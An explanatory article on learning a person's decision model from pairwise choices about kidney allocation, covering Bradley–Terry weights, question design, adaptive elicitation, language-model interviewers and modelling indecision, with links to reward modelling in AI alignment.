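# Learning a person's decision model from their choices and correcting it with their own account

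## What is being modelled, and the steps from questions to a checked model

A decision model is a rule, fitted to one person's answers, that predicts what that person would choose in a new case. To build one, researchers ask the person to decide several dozen short cases with different details, then search for a rule that reproduces the answers. Psychologists were doing this with clinicians in the 1950s, and *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) modelled a clinician's judgment as a weighted sum of the facts about a patient. AI researchers have since taken up the method, partly because they want software to act on people's priorities where there is no established right answer. Some now also show the person the fitted rule, ask whether it is right, and let the person change it.

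### The kidney task and its arithmetic

Much of this research asks people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) analyses answers from 404 members of the public, who each answered 60 such questions per session over three to five sessions. They were laypeople deciding invented cases, so their answers may differ from those of transplant doctors.

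Each question is a scenario query, a short description of a case for the person to decide. It is also a pairwise comparison, because the person chooses between two options. An option's features are its described properties. Here the options were patients, and each had eight features: child dependents, life years gained from the transplant, years on the waiting list, expected weekly working hours afterwards, obesity level, alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis, past violent crimes, and the chance that the body rejects the kidney. Some are medical and some are not, since laypeople regard both kinds as morally relevant.

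The simplest model gives every feature a weight, a number saying how strongly that feature moves the prediction. Multiplying each of a patient's feature values by its weight and adding up the results gives the patient's score. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, then turns the two scores into a probability:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

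The probability of choosing A is one half when the scores are equal, and it approaches 1 as A's score increases relative to the other option's. The logarithm of the odds of choosing A equals the difference between the scores.

Suppose one person's answers give a weight of 0.8 to each dependent and 0.1 to each life year gained, and that nothing else matters to them. Patient A has two dependents and would gain 5 years. Patient B has no dependents and would gain 15 years.

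| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Dependents | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 0 × 0.8 = 0 |
| Life years gained | 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 | 15 × 0.1 = 1.5 |
| Score | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The difference is 0.6, so the model predicts A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.6), or about 0.65. It therefore predicts that the person will choose the other option in about a third of pairs this close.

The ratio of the weights gives the trade-off, so one dependent counts for as much as eight life years. If B stood to gain 21 years instead of 15, the scores would be equal. The size of each weight depends on its unit, so the ratio doesn't mean that dependents matter eight times as much as length of life to this person. If life gained were measured in decades, its weight would be 1.0, which is larger than the weight on dependents. The overall size of the weights reflects how consistently the person answers. Doubling both weights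 leaves the trade-off unchanged but raises the probability of choosing A from 0.65 to 0.77.

### Choices, process and endorsed priorities

A decision model can be right about a person's choices, about how the person decides, or about the priorities the person would endorse on reflection. Researchers do not always say which of these they are trying to model, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

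Choices are the easiest to check. Researchers fit the model without some of the person's answers (the held-out choices), then count how many of those it predicts correctly. This check is enough for someone who only wants to predict choices.

Process means the steps that lead the person from the facts to a decision. Hoffman saw no need to make it a separate target. He defined a mental process as a function linking information to judgment, "a set of intervening variables, nothing more", and held that a model describes the process adequately once it predicts the judgments well. But a model can predict the judgments a researcher asks for and still get the steps wrong. In the kidney example, a person might care whether a patient has dependents but not how many, and give 1.6 points if there are any. For the pair above, this person's scores are the same as the linear model's, 2.1 and 1.5. If A instead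 has three dependents and B has one, with equal life years, the linear model predicts A with probability 0.83, while the person has no preference. A researcher whose questions seldom compare two patients who both have dependents would not notice the error.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, found something close to this in practice. On one set of real kidney decisions, a linear model and a more flexible one that can represent such thresholds both predicted 90% of choices on average. The researchers then simulated a decider using threshold rules they had written themselves. The linear model scored 74% and the flexible one 76%, a small gap, but only the flexible model revealed the thresholds. They needed the simulation because nobody has a written copy of a real person's rules to compare with the model.

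Whether a model needs to reproduce a person's decision process, as well as predict their choices, depends on its use. Cousins and colleagues accept that a recommender system may not need to. They argue that a kidney allocation model does, because there is no ground truth to check its decisions against and the person has to judge its reasoning instead. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about who should get a kidney. One participant worried about AI systems because "They don't have my thought process."

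Endorsed priorities are the ones a person would stand by after thinking them over. A model can miss these while getting everything else right, because people do not always choose as they would wish to. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) imagine a "smart" pantry that learns what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The owner has been rationing Doritos by buying small bags, but the pantry starts stocking large ones. Its predictions are excellent, but the owner now eats far more Doritos than they want to and has mixed feelings about the pantry. The paper also gives a medical example. Radiologists may make as many as 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start, and a model trained to predict their diagnoses also learns the errors they make when tired.

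The same could happen with kidneys. A fitted model might show that someone consistently gives obese patients lower priority, and that person might then say that obesity should not count. The model would be accurate, possibly even about how the person decides, but still the wrong one to give an AI system. Conversely, a person may endorse a description that makes their decisions sound fairer than they are. Cousins and colleagues see merit in having an AI system follow either the process people use or an idealised version of it, and leave open which it should follow.

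It is also unclear how settled these priorities are before anyone asks about them. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out that in unfamiliar settings people often form their preferences by reflecting, rather than having them beforehand. Few laypeople have already decided how kidneys should be allocated, and four of the 20 interviewees changed an opinion while explaining it. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, hope that algorithms can act as thought partners and bring people closer to what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, where a person's general principles and particular judgments agree after the person has revised each in light of the other. It seems safest to treat endorsement, the person's judgment that a model or its prediction represents them well, as made at a particular time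 and open to revision after more thought.

### Why researchers want a readable model and a second source of evidence

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people want, are interested in decision models because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from those comparisons to score responses, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The reward model commonly uses the Bradley–Terry formula from the kidney example, with thousands of learned features instead of eight named ones.

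Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, identify two problems with this approach. First, a choice does not show the reasons for it. If a student picks Brown University over Penn State, people assume that small classes influenced the choice and alphabetical order did not, but a standard model treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible cause. Second, nobody can read the resulting model, so the people whose choices it was built from cannot inspect, contest or correct it. A short list of named features with weights deals with the second problem but only eases the first, because two features that usually rise and fall together in the questions are still hard to tell apart.

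An obvious remedy is to ask the person, which brings in a distinction from economics between revealed and stated priorities. Researchers infer revealed priorities from a person's choices, while stated priorities are what the person reports in ratings, rankings or free text. Economists often class answers to hypothetical questions as stated preferences too, because the answers have no real consequences. Here, hypothetical choices count as revealed, and only the person's descriptions of their priorities count as stated. As *Alignment Revisited* (2025) summarises the older literature, stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions and what is socially acceptable to say, while revealed preferences come from behaviour under constraints and trade-offs. If so, we should expect the two to differ, and the difference doesn't show which one to believe.

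If people could describe their own priorities well, the questions would be unnecessary. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well people can do this with money at stake. Their 267 participants chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then, while still able to look at those choices, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. An agent given only the past choices predicted 74% of the person's decisions on 13 new pairs, compared with 71% for an agent given only the instructions and 65% for one given no information about the person. The instructions were therefore informative, though slightly less so than the choices. On average, two well-chosen past choices were as informative as the instructions.

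The problem was mostly how people wrote their instructions. When the researchers had an AI model write the instructions from the same 13 choices, accuracy rose to 73%, about the same as using the choices directly. When asked to pick one of the two agents, participants chose the more accurate one 56% of the time, excluding ties, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Their own written instructions did predict better for 28% of them, so discarding the account would be a mistake for a sizeable minority. The gap could be larger or smaller for decisions about kidneys, since choices between lotteries have no moral content and give people little to be embarrassed about.

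Some parts of a person's account seem more reliable than others. Many interviewees in the kidney study said that assigning weights to features came closest to how they decided, but when Keswani and colleagues pressed them, they could say only which features mattered more, not give precise numbers. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) likewise reports that people find exact weights much harder to specify than a ranking. Many interviewees also shifted from describing their own strategy to describing the policy they would recommend. Such a description is a poor record of how they decided, though it may show fairly well which priorities they endorse.

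For these reasons, a person's account works better as a second source of evidence than as the standard for judging the model. Suppose someone says that waiting time matters a great deal, but the fitted weight on it is near zero. The model may have the wrong form, or it may have been fitted to too few answers. The person may have misdescribed what they do, or described what they think they ought to do. Or they may have answered the questions carelessly. Each explanation requires a different fix, and the disagreement alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

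### The steps in order

The procedure runs as follows, although individual studies merge steps or leave some out.

1. Choose the features. The researchers decide which properties the cases will describe. A person can reveal no priority about a property that is missing from the list.
2. Ask. The person decides a series of scenario queries. Good ones contain trade-offs. Keswani and colleagues print an example pair in which one patient does at least as well as the other on all eight features, and an answer to such a question says little about how the person weighs one feature against another.
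3. Fit. Software finds the weights that make the person's answers most probable. If the person is to check the result, it has to be an interpretable model, one whose parts they can read and judge as a description of how they decide.
4. Compare the model with the person's account. Researchers collect stated priorities and set them beside the fitted weights. In the kidney study, people who finished all five sessions rated each feature, ranked the eight, and described their strategy in words.
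5. Take corrections. The person moves a slider or edits a sentence. Wojtowicz and colleagues show people what the model would infer from each choice and let them keep, remove or regrade each inference. The edits become a feedback prior, a starting estimate of the weights that pulls the fitted weights towards it.
6. Repeat. The researchers refit the model and ask new questions, preferably where the model is unsure or where the choices and the account disagree.
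7. Test. The researchers score the model on held-out choices and ask the person whether they endorse it. The score measures success with choices, and the person's verdict bears on endorsed priorities. Neither establishes that the model has the process right.

The steps before the test should not change how the person chooses in it. Someone who has just approved a description of their priorities may try to live up to it in later choices, which would make the model look better than it is. To guard against this, Ellis and Huang did not tell participants during their second set of choices that those choices would be used to grade the agents.

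## Choosing the features and writing the scenario questions

Researchers usually draw the list of features from earlier work. For the kidney study with 404 participants, Keswani and colleagues chose their eight features after reviewing transplant practice and previous studies. A list made this way covers what tends to matter to people in general. To find out what matters to one particular person, researchers need to ask them, preferably before they see any scenarios.

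### Asking which features matter

The interview study by Keswani and colleagues gives a detailed example of how to do this. The researchers recruited 20 members of the American public through Prolific, an online platform for finding study participants, and paid each at least $20, with more for interviews longer than 45 minutes. The interviewer explained dialysis and transplants, then asked the participant to imagine joining a hospital committee that was writing new rules for allocating kidneys. The interviewer then asked, as open questions, which features of a patient should count and which should not.

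The interviewer then went through a prepared list and asked about anything the participant had not mentioned. The list had nine items: age, life years gained, dependents, past behaviour such as drinking or smoking, criminal record, obesity, years on the waiting list, other illnesses, and working hours after the transplant. If the list had come first, nobody could have told which features the participant would have thought of alone.

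Participants then decided three pairwise comparisons while thinking out loud. The researchers tailored the first to each person with a short script that took two features the participant had called relevant, made them favour different patients, and kept everything else equal. Someone who cared about dependents and waiting time might compare a patient with three dependents who had waited one year with a patient with no dependents who had waited seven. The other two comparisons were the same for everyone, and the researchers picked them because people in an earlier study had often changed their answers to them.

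Almost all participants brought up age without prompting, and almost all said that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should not count. They agreed much less about the rest. Even when people agreed that a feature was relevant, they often used it differently. Some counted years on the waiting list as a sign of urgency, some because a long wait meant a long time suffering on dialysis, and some because they thought it fair to serve people in order, which would make every extra year count. But four participants thought waiting time important only from about 5 to 10 years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live 5 to 10 years on average. This is a good reason to give every participant the same background briefing and to keep a record of it.

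Drinking and smoking divided people in a similar way. Some participants asked whether the patient would take care of the new kidney, while others held patients responsible for damaging the old one. A patient who gave up drinking five years ago is a good candidate on the first view but may not be on the second, and the feature "drinks per day before diagnosis" has the same value under both.

### What a fixed list would have missed

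Almost every interviewee named the patient's age among the first things they considered, but it is not one of the six features in the interview comparisons or the eight in the larger study. The feature for life years gained partly accounts for age, since several interviewees used age as a rough guide to life expectancy. It doesn't capture the view of two participants that dependents mattered only if the children were young, or if the patient was young enough for that to be likely. Interviewees also raised three other factors that both lists leave out: whether a heavy drinker has had treatment, whether obesity has a genetic or medical cause, and how urgent the transplant is apart from the time already spent waiting.

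When a scenario leaves out a fact that people need, they may guess it. Six of the 20 participants said they were unsure of their decisions, and some said that more information about the patients might change their minds. Keswani and colleagues point out that someone who makes different assumptions at different times will give inconsistent answers. A model fitted to those answers would treat the inconsistency as noise, even though the person may have applied the same rule every time.

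When asked open questions, people can forget features or rule out ones they later use. Several participants discussed drinking and smoking only after the interviewer raised them. Another said that working hours should not count, then got stuck on them during the second comparison, "even though I said that shouldn't matter", because they seemed to indicate quality of life after the transplant. It therefore seems wise to keep a feature in some of the scenarios even after the person has dismissed it. If its fitted weight is close to zero, the choices support what the person said. If not, the researchers can ask about the discrepancy. However, every added feature adds another line to read in each scenario and another weight to estimate.

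### Rules and doubts behind the answers

The interviews also showed which decision rules the scenarios must be able to detect. Ten of the 20 participants applied a threshold to some feature or otherwise transformed its value. Many simplified the comparison before deciding by ignoring features they thought irrelevant, differences they thought small, or features on which both patients had passed some cutoff. One participant ignored a two-year difference in waiting time because the difference in life years was larger, and three cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Some then decided by the most important remaining feature, while others gave each patient points and compared the totals.

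The third comparison shows how little a choice reveals about the reasons and doubts behind it. One patient was underweight, had a dependent and would gain 10 years of life, while the other had no dependents and would gain 20. Twelve of the 20 participants chose the first patient. One of them thought the advantages cancelled out and chose based on time on the waiting list. Another reasoned that ten more years would let the parent see a child into adulthood, but added that they would not sleep well after making the decision. A survey would have recorded the same answer from both, and would not have recorded the second person's doubt unless it offered a "cannot decide" option.

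These numbers are small, and people's explanations may leave out things that influenced them. Still, if around half of a group uses thresholds, the scenarios should include pairs that can reveal them, such as pairs in which both patients have dependents. Checking whether dependents matter more for young patients requires scenarios that vary both age and dependents.

### Composing a set of scenarios

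*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical set of questions. Its two kidney studies had 30 and 82 participants, who answered 60 questions per session for up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the first study, each session had 52 random scenarios, six that recurred in every session, and two attention checks. The second study showed each of the six recurring scenarios twice per session, leaving 46 random ones.

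In a random scenario, software draws every feature value for both patients at random. When it draws the values independently, the features aren't correlated across the questions, so their effects are easier to separate. Random drawing also requires no guess about what the person cares about, but it wastes some questions on pairs with no trade-off. The first study used four features with three possible values each. If all values are equally likely, one patient is at least as good as the other on all four features in 31 of every 81 random pairs (38%). With eight features the share falls to a few per cent at most, but if a person cares about only two of them, those two will still favour the same patient about half the time.

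Researchers can build other scenarios by hand to force a trade-off. Keswani and colleagues did this for their six recurring scenarios, which had three levels of difficulty. In the easiest two, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. The middle two had two features on each side and four equal, and the hardest two had four on each side. Boerstler and colleagues instead chose three scenarios that almost everyone would agree on and three that would split people. In one of the easy ones, 99% of answers favoured a patient with two dependents and 20 years to gain over one with no dependents and 5 years to gain. Repeating both easy and hard scenarios is useful because a changed answer suggests carelessness if the question was easy but may reflect real doubt if it was hard.

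An attention check is a question with an obvious answer. In the checks used by Boerstler and colleagues, one patient would lose years of life by getting the kidney. The researchers discarded any session in which the participant failed a check. In the larger study, 183 of 1,410 participants (13%) failed at least one. Some wrong answers could also be accidental, so the second of the two earlier studies asked people to confirm each choice. Participants changed their choice in fewer than 2% of trials on the recurring scenarios, which suggests that accidents explain few of the wrong answers.

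Finally, the software shuffles the order of the features and swaps the patients between left and right. This makes repeated scenarios harder to recognise. It also prevents a habit, such as reading only the top line or favouring the patient on the left, from looking like a moral priority.

Another format asks the person to fill in a blank, such as how many life years patient B in the earlier example would have to gain to match patient A. The interview study suggests using this format to find the point at which a person is indifferent between two options. It also notes that in older research on economic preferences, people's answers to such questions implied different priorities from their choices. People also struggle to give exact weights, so a few fill-in questions are probably better as a check on the model than as the main source of data.

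### Letting earlier answers pick the next question

A random question takes no account of what the person has already revealed. Active learning, a family of machine-learning methods in which software chooses the questions, tries to get more out of each one. The Bayesian version works as follows:

1. Begin with a distribution over possible weights, known as a prior, which says how plausible each set of weights is before the person has answered anything.
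2. For each candidate question, calculate how much the answer would reduce the uncertainty about the weights on average.
3. Ask the question with the largest expected reduction.
4. Multiply the probability of each set of weights by the probability it gave to the person's actual answer, and rescale so that the total is 1. Then return to step 2.

The quantity in step 2 is the expected information gain, which *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces to a 1956 paper by Lindley. For a question with two possible answers it is

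expected gain = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

Here p is the probability of choosing A under one set of weights, and both averages are over all the sets of weights still under consideration. The entropy H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures how unpredictable an answer is. It equals 1 bit when p is one half and 0 when the answer is certain.

Suppose we know that a person gives each life year a weight of 0.1 and each dependent a weight of either 0.8 or 0.2, with both values equally likely. Learning which value is right would give us 1 bit of information. The table compares four possible questions.

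| Question | P(choose A) if weight is 0.8 | P(choose A) if weight is 0.2 | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are identical | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A: 2 dependents, 15 years; B: none, 5 years | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| A: 2 dependents, 5 years; B: none, 15 years | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| A: 4 dependents, 5 years; B: none, 25 years | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

The answer to the first question is impossible to predict, but it gives no information about the person's weight because both weights lead to the same prediction. The last question is the best of the four because the two weights make opposite choices fairly likely. If the person chooses A, the probability that their weight is 0.8 rises from 0.50 to 0.77, and a second such answer would raise it to 0.92. With many features, software does the same calculation for a large sample of possible weight sets.

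*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* tested this method on news recommendations. OpenAI's GPT-4 proposed ten features of articles and ranked them by likely importance, and the ranking set the prior. Software then picked the most informative comparison, and GPT-4 put it into words. About 40 people in each condition answered questions for five minutes and then chose between 15 pairs of real articles. Comparisons selected by information gain led to better predictions than comparisons GPT-4 devised without that calculation. But predictions became significantly worse when participants had to interpret the bare feature codes themselves, so questions need to be easy to understand as well as informative.

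The prior can also help direct questions to specific gaps. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, studied people teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. Their software built its prior by keeping what earlier demonstrations had shown about well-taught features, discarding what the demonstrations implied about poorly taught ones, and assuming that irrelevant features had weights near zero. In simulation this beat the standard method by 13% after five questions and 11% after ten. In a study with 12 people who answered ten questions per task, this prior helped, as did a sentence telling participants which feature was still uncertain. The sentence also reduced their reported workload.

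An interview about kidneys could supply a similar prior, with wide uncertainty about the features a person cares about and weights near zero for those they dismissed. Those weights should still be able to move away from zero, given the participant who ended up using working hours. Borrowing the explanatory sentence seems riskier, because researchers in a kidney study are trying to measure how much a person prioritises one feature over the others, and telling them to focus on dependents could change that. Merker and colleagues gave their participants the objectives to teach, so there was a right answer to recover, though one participant was still unsure how much to prioritise the named feature.

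### The case against adaptive questions for moral priorities

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, argue that these methods rely on assumptions that moral judgments often violate. They simulated deciders with known rules, asked each between 5 and 50 questions, and tested the fitted linear model on 1,000 new comparisons. They compared random questions with two adaptive methods, the Bayesian one and one that asks the question whose answer the current model predicts with the least confidence. Both adaptive methods beat random questions when the simulated deciders were consistent and used a weighted sum. They then broke these assumptions one at a time, with 50 simulated deciders in each setting.

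In one set of simulations, simulated deciders changed their priorities after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some dropped all but one feature, some went from one feature to all of them, and some switched to completely new weights. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered. After a complete switch, it overtook random questioning within 20 further questions on average. With ten features and a late change, both adaptive methods often did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse, having chosen their questions using answers that no longer described the decider.

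Adaptive questions also had less of an advantage when the software fitted the wrong form of model. When deciders used if-then rules and the software fitted a weighted sum, the Bayesian method was only slightly ahead after 30 questions if there were many features, and neither adaptive method was ahead if there were few. The advantage over random questions also shrank as deciders used more features hidden from the software, or more combinations in which one feature changed the importance of another.

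The Bayesian method stayed ahead when noise affected only the final answer, even if deciders made many errors on close calls. But if the weights varied from question to question, it helped only when the variation was small.

How worrying this is depends on how real people answer, which the simulations can't show because they include no human answers. Most of the failures remove an advantage over random questions rather than doing harm. But the thresholds, missing facts and changed opinions in the interviews give some reason to expect trouble. Keswani and colleagues suggest fixes such as ignoring early answers, giving recent ones more weight, or letting the software consider rules as well as weighted sums, but most of these require knowing which problem to expect.

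Keeping plenty of random questions also helps when comparing models. Adaptive software picks questions that are informative for the model it is fitting, and earlier research cited in the same paper found that such data can be less useful for training other models. Someone who wants to compare a weighted sum with a rule-based model on the same answers should therefore not have all the questions picked to suit one of them.

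### Interviews by a language model

A human interviewer can ask why, but 20 interviews took the researchers about six months. Language models can ask open questions faster. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, ran an early test with 388 participants. Each person spent up to five minutes specifying what they wanted, and GPT-4 then predicted their answers to new cases. In some groups GPT-4 asked the questions, which were open-ended, yes-or-no, or about example cases it had made up. Other groups either described their preferences in writing without help or labelled existing examples. The topics were which articles the person would like to read, which email addresses a website should accept, and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread.

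GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than people's own descriptions in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 on a measure that also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better than descriptions in every topic. Participants generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less. The descriptions did poorly partly because people overlooked cases. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. The evidence is weaker for moral questions, because the study had too few participants to establish a difference on the question about stolen bread.

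In the later news study, people complained that GPT-4's open-ended questions were repetitive, and one said the chatbot seemed to have its own "agenda". GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these complaints are weak evidence about current models. A more lasting finding is that the open-ended conversations were most useful when a language model also made the predictions, while the best results overall came from carefully chosen comparisons and explicit weights. Free-text answers can't go straight into a Bradley–Terry model, so it is more natural to use them here to find the features, along with any thresholds or exceptions, before the comparisons begin.

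Newer work trains the model that asks the questions instead of relying on instructions alone. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), the trained model starts with broad topics and moves on to details, as the kidney interviewers did. The researchers built the training data to follow that order, so the result shows that a model can learn it, but not whether it is the best order for finding out what people care about.

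### How many questions, and of which kind

The studies differ widely in what they ask of a participant.

| Method | What one person did | Approximate cost to them |
|---|---|---|
| Interview (Keswani and colleagues) | Open questions, a nine-item list, three comparisons with reasons | 45 minutes |
| Fixed set of scenarios (Boerstler and colleagues) | 60 choices per session | 8 to 10 minutes per session |
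| Adaptive comparisons (Merker and colleagues) | 10 choices per task | Not reported in minutes |
| Language-model questions (Li and colleagues) | Typed or yes-or-no answers | 5 minutes |

The figure for the fixed set comes from the second kidney study, where people took 7 to 10 seconds on average to answer the recurring scenarios. That is quick for a decision about who gets a kidney, and it may be one reason thinking out loud brought up considerations that a survey would not. Returning for more sessions is a bigger burden than answering the questions. Of the 1,227 people in the larger study who passed every attention check, only 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. The people who remain may be more patient or more interested than those who leave.

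None of these studies establishes the right number of questions. For a model with about eight features, a reasonable plan would be 10 or 15 minutes of open questions, asked by a person or a language model, followed by about 60 choices in one sitting. Two of the choices could be attention checks, about ten could be repeats, and perhaps a dozen could be adaptive. The rest should be random, with some set aside for testing. The adaptive choices should come late, when the person has had time to settle on an approach, and could also target points where the person's account and choices disagree.

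Some people will want fewer questions or a different kind. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), a study of software that questions its users, suggests that reactions to being questioned vary more from person to person than from task to task. For someone with little patience, shortening the feature list is probably better than asking too few questions about a long one. The opening conversation can help researchers decide which features to drop.

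## Allowing for indecision and for priorities that single comparisons miss

Most of the scenario queries described so far force a choice between two patients, and researchers treat the answers as samples of the rule the person wants, where a rule is anything that picks an outcome for every possible case. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that this assumes, first, that people can always decide and, second, that their answers about single cases reveal how they want a whole rule to behave. Their evidence comes mostly from proofs and simulations, but an older survey about kidneys tests the first assumption on people.

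### What people do when they may decline to choose

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups 15 questions about which patient should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. One group of 60 people had to choose a patient. The other group of 62 could also answer "flip a coin", and gave that answer 30% of the time.

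People who choose to flip a coin seem to lean toward the more popular patient, though less strongly than everyone else. Researchers often treat their answer as a tie. If it were, people forced to choose would pick at random, and counting each coin flip as half a vote for each patient would reproduce the forced group's results. But the more popular patient got 83% of the votes in the forced group and only 77% in the other group when coin flips counted as half-votes. Ignoring the coin flips gave 89%, which is also significantly different from 83%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have flipped a coin must have chosen the more popular patient about 71% of the time when forced.

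McElfresh and colleagues also describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker when forced to choose, but most flipped a coin when given that option. In a model fitted to the forced choices, a difference of one drink a week would be enough to decide who gets a kidney.

In a second survey, 264 people each received 40 random comparisons, and half of them were given the option to flip a coin. Of the 132 people with that option, 26 never used it. For each of the other 106, the researchers used half of the person's answers to fit several explanations of when that person flips a coin, then tested the explanations on the other half.

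| The person flips a coin when | People for whom this fitted best |
|---|---|
| the patients' scores are close | 29 |
| both scores are high | 22 |
| the scores are far apart | 11 |
| both scores are low | 8 |
| neither patient is clearly better on every feature | 0 |

A neural network, which doesn't explain the coin flips, fitted best for 30 people, and two simpler baselines did for the other six. Some of these classifications are probably wrong, because the models were fitted to only 20 answers per person. But it seems unlikely that everyone means the same thing by a coin flip. Some people may choose it because they think a lottery is the fair way to decide, not because they are undecided.

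The kidney interviews contain signs of indecision too. Flanigan and Si searched the 20 transcripts for hedging, self-correction, going back and forth, statements that the choice was hard, and discomfort with having to choose. They found at least one of these signs in 18 transcripts, and in 8 of those, signs appeared on two or more of the three comparisons. The measure is generous because it counts phrases like "I guess" and because thinking out loud encourages people to go back and forth.

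### Conflict and indifference

People can be undecided because little is at stake for them or because a great deal is. Flanigan and Si call the first state indifference, as when a runaway trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich, and the second conflict, as when it will kill either your mother or 1,000 strangers. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish the two, because it uses only the difference between the two options' scores.

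Their model adds up the points in favour of each option separately. Call the totals S_A and S_B. The person is

- indifferent if S_A + S_B is below some minimum,
- conflicted if S_A + S_B reaches that minimum but the difference between S_A and S_B is less than a fraction c of their sum,
- decided otherwise.

Take the person from the earlier kidney example, who gives 0.8 points to each dependent and 0.1 to each life year. Suppose the minimum is 0.25 points and c is also 0.25.

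| Difference between the patients | Points for A | Points for B | Difference ÷ sum | State | P(choose A) under Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has 2 more dependents, B gains 10 more years | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.23 | Conflicted | 0.65 |
| A gains 6 more years | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | Decided | 0.65 |
| A gains 1 more year | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | Indifferent | 0.52 |

Bradley–Terry gives the same prediction for the first two pairs, although the person finds one of them agonising and the other easy. A hospital committee using the model would presumably want to know which pair was agonising. Flanigan and Si make a similar point about combining several people's views: a person could easily compromise when they are indifferent, but any answer will trouble them when they are conflicted.

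### What forced answers do to the weights

Forcing people to choose would do no harm if they resolved their indecision with exactly the noise that Bradley–Terry assumes. Flanigan and Si simulated people who resolve it in other ways. They generated 40 sets of true weights on five features, then used software to pose adaptively chosen questions until its estimates settled. The simulated people answered as Bradley–Terry predicts unless they were conflicted or indifferent, with the thresholds for both set at 0.25. In those cases they flipped a coin, followed their most important priority, or picked the candidate most similar to themselves.

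The fitted weights were off by 14% to 24% of the maximum possible error. Error is the sum of the absolute errors in the weights, which can't exceed 2 when each set of weights adds up to 1. Following the top priority inflated that priority's weight in 38 of 40 runs, by 0.13 on average. Choosing the most similar candidate moved the weights towards the simulated person's own characteristics in 35 of 40 runs. Coin flips added error in no particular direction.

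To see how much these errors affect decisions, the researchers had the fitted model pick one of five candidates and measured how much worse its pick was than the best candidate under the true weights. They report the average loss as a share of the typical gap between the best and worst candidates, and the worst-case loss as a share of the largest possible gap.

| How people resolved indecision | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
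|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.5% | 21% |
| Top priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Similarity to themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average is so much lower than the worst case because wrong weights do harm only when they change which candidate ranks first. In random cases they seldom do, and when they do, the candidates are usually close. In the worst case, the features the model overweights favour one candidate and the features it underweights favour the other.

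A smaller example with two features shows the size of the effect. Suppose the true weights are 0.6 on dependents and 0.4 on waiting time, and the fitted weights are 0.76 and 0.24, an error of 16% of the maximum. Each feature runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means three dependents or nine years of waiting. Patient A has waited nine years and has no dependents. Patient B has one dependent and has just joined the list.

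| | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Fitted weights | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The fitted model narrowly picks B, for a loss of 0.2, a fifth of the largest possible gap. But if both features vary evenly and independently, the two sets of weights lead to different choices in only 9% of random pairs, and the average loss is about 2% of the average gap.

Forcing people to choose looks fairly harmless if the only goal is good decisions on ordinary cases. It is more worrying if the person will read the weights and judge whether they are right, because the weights are wrong even where the decisions are fine. A test on random held-out choices would probably miss this problem. Real patients are not random combinations of features, so the average loss in practice could be higher or lower than in the simulations.

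### Learning from "cannot decide"

The obvious remedy is to let people say that they can't decide, and to use that answer instead of throwing it away. Such an answer can be more informative than a choice. Suppose someone cannot decide between a patient with two more dependents and a patient who would gain ten more years, and we know that c is 0.25. If one dependent is worth r life years to this person, they are conflicted only when

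|2r − 10| < 0.25 × (2r + 10)

which puts r between 3 and 8.3. If we had forced them to choose and they had picked the patient with dependents, we would have learned only that r is probably above 5. A choice limits the trade-off on one side, while "cannot decide" limits it on both.

Flanigan and Si tested this in simulations of up to 100 adaptive questions. At moderate thresholds (0.4 for both), software that used reports of indecision brought the weight error below 0.05 after about 25 questions, on the scale that runs to 2, and to 0.014 after 100. Learning from forced answers left an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even though these simulated people resolved their indecision exactly as Bradley–Terry assumes. Dropping every question the person couldn't answer left a larger error, 0.34, because the dropped questions are not a random sample.

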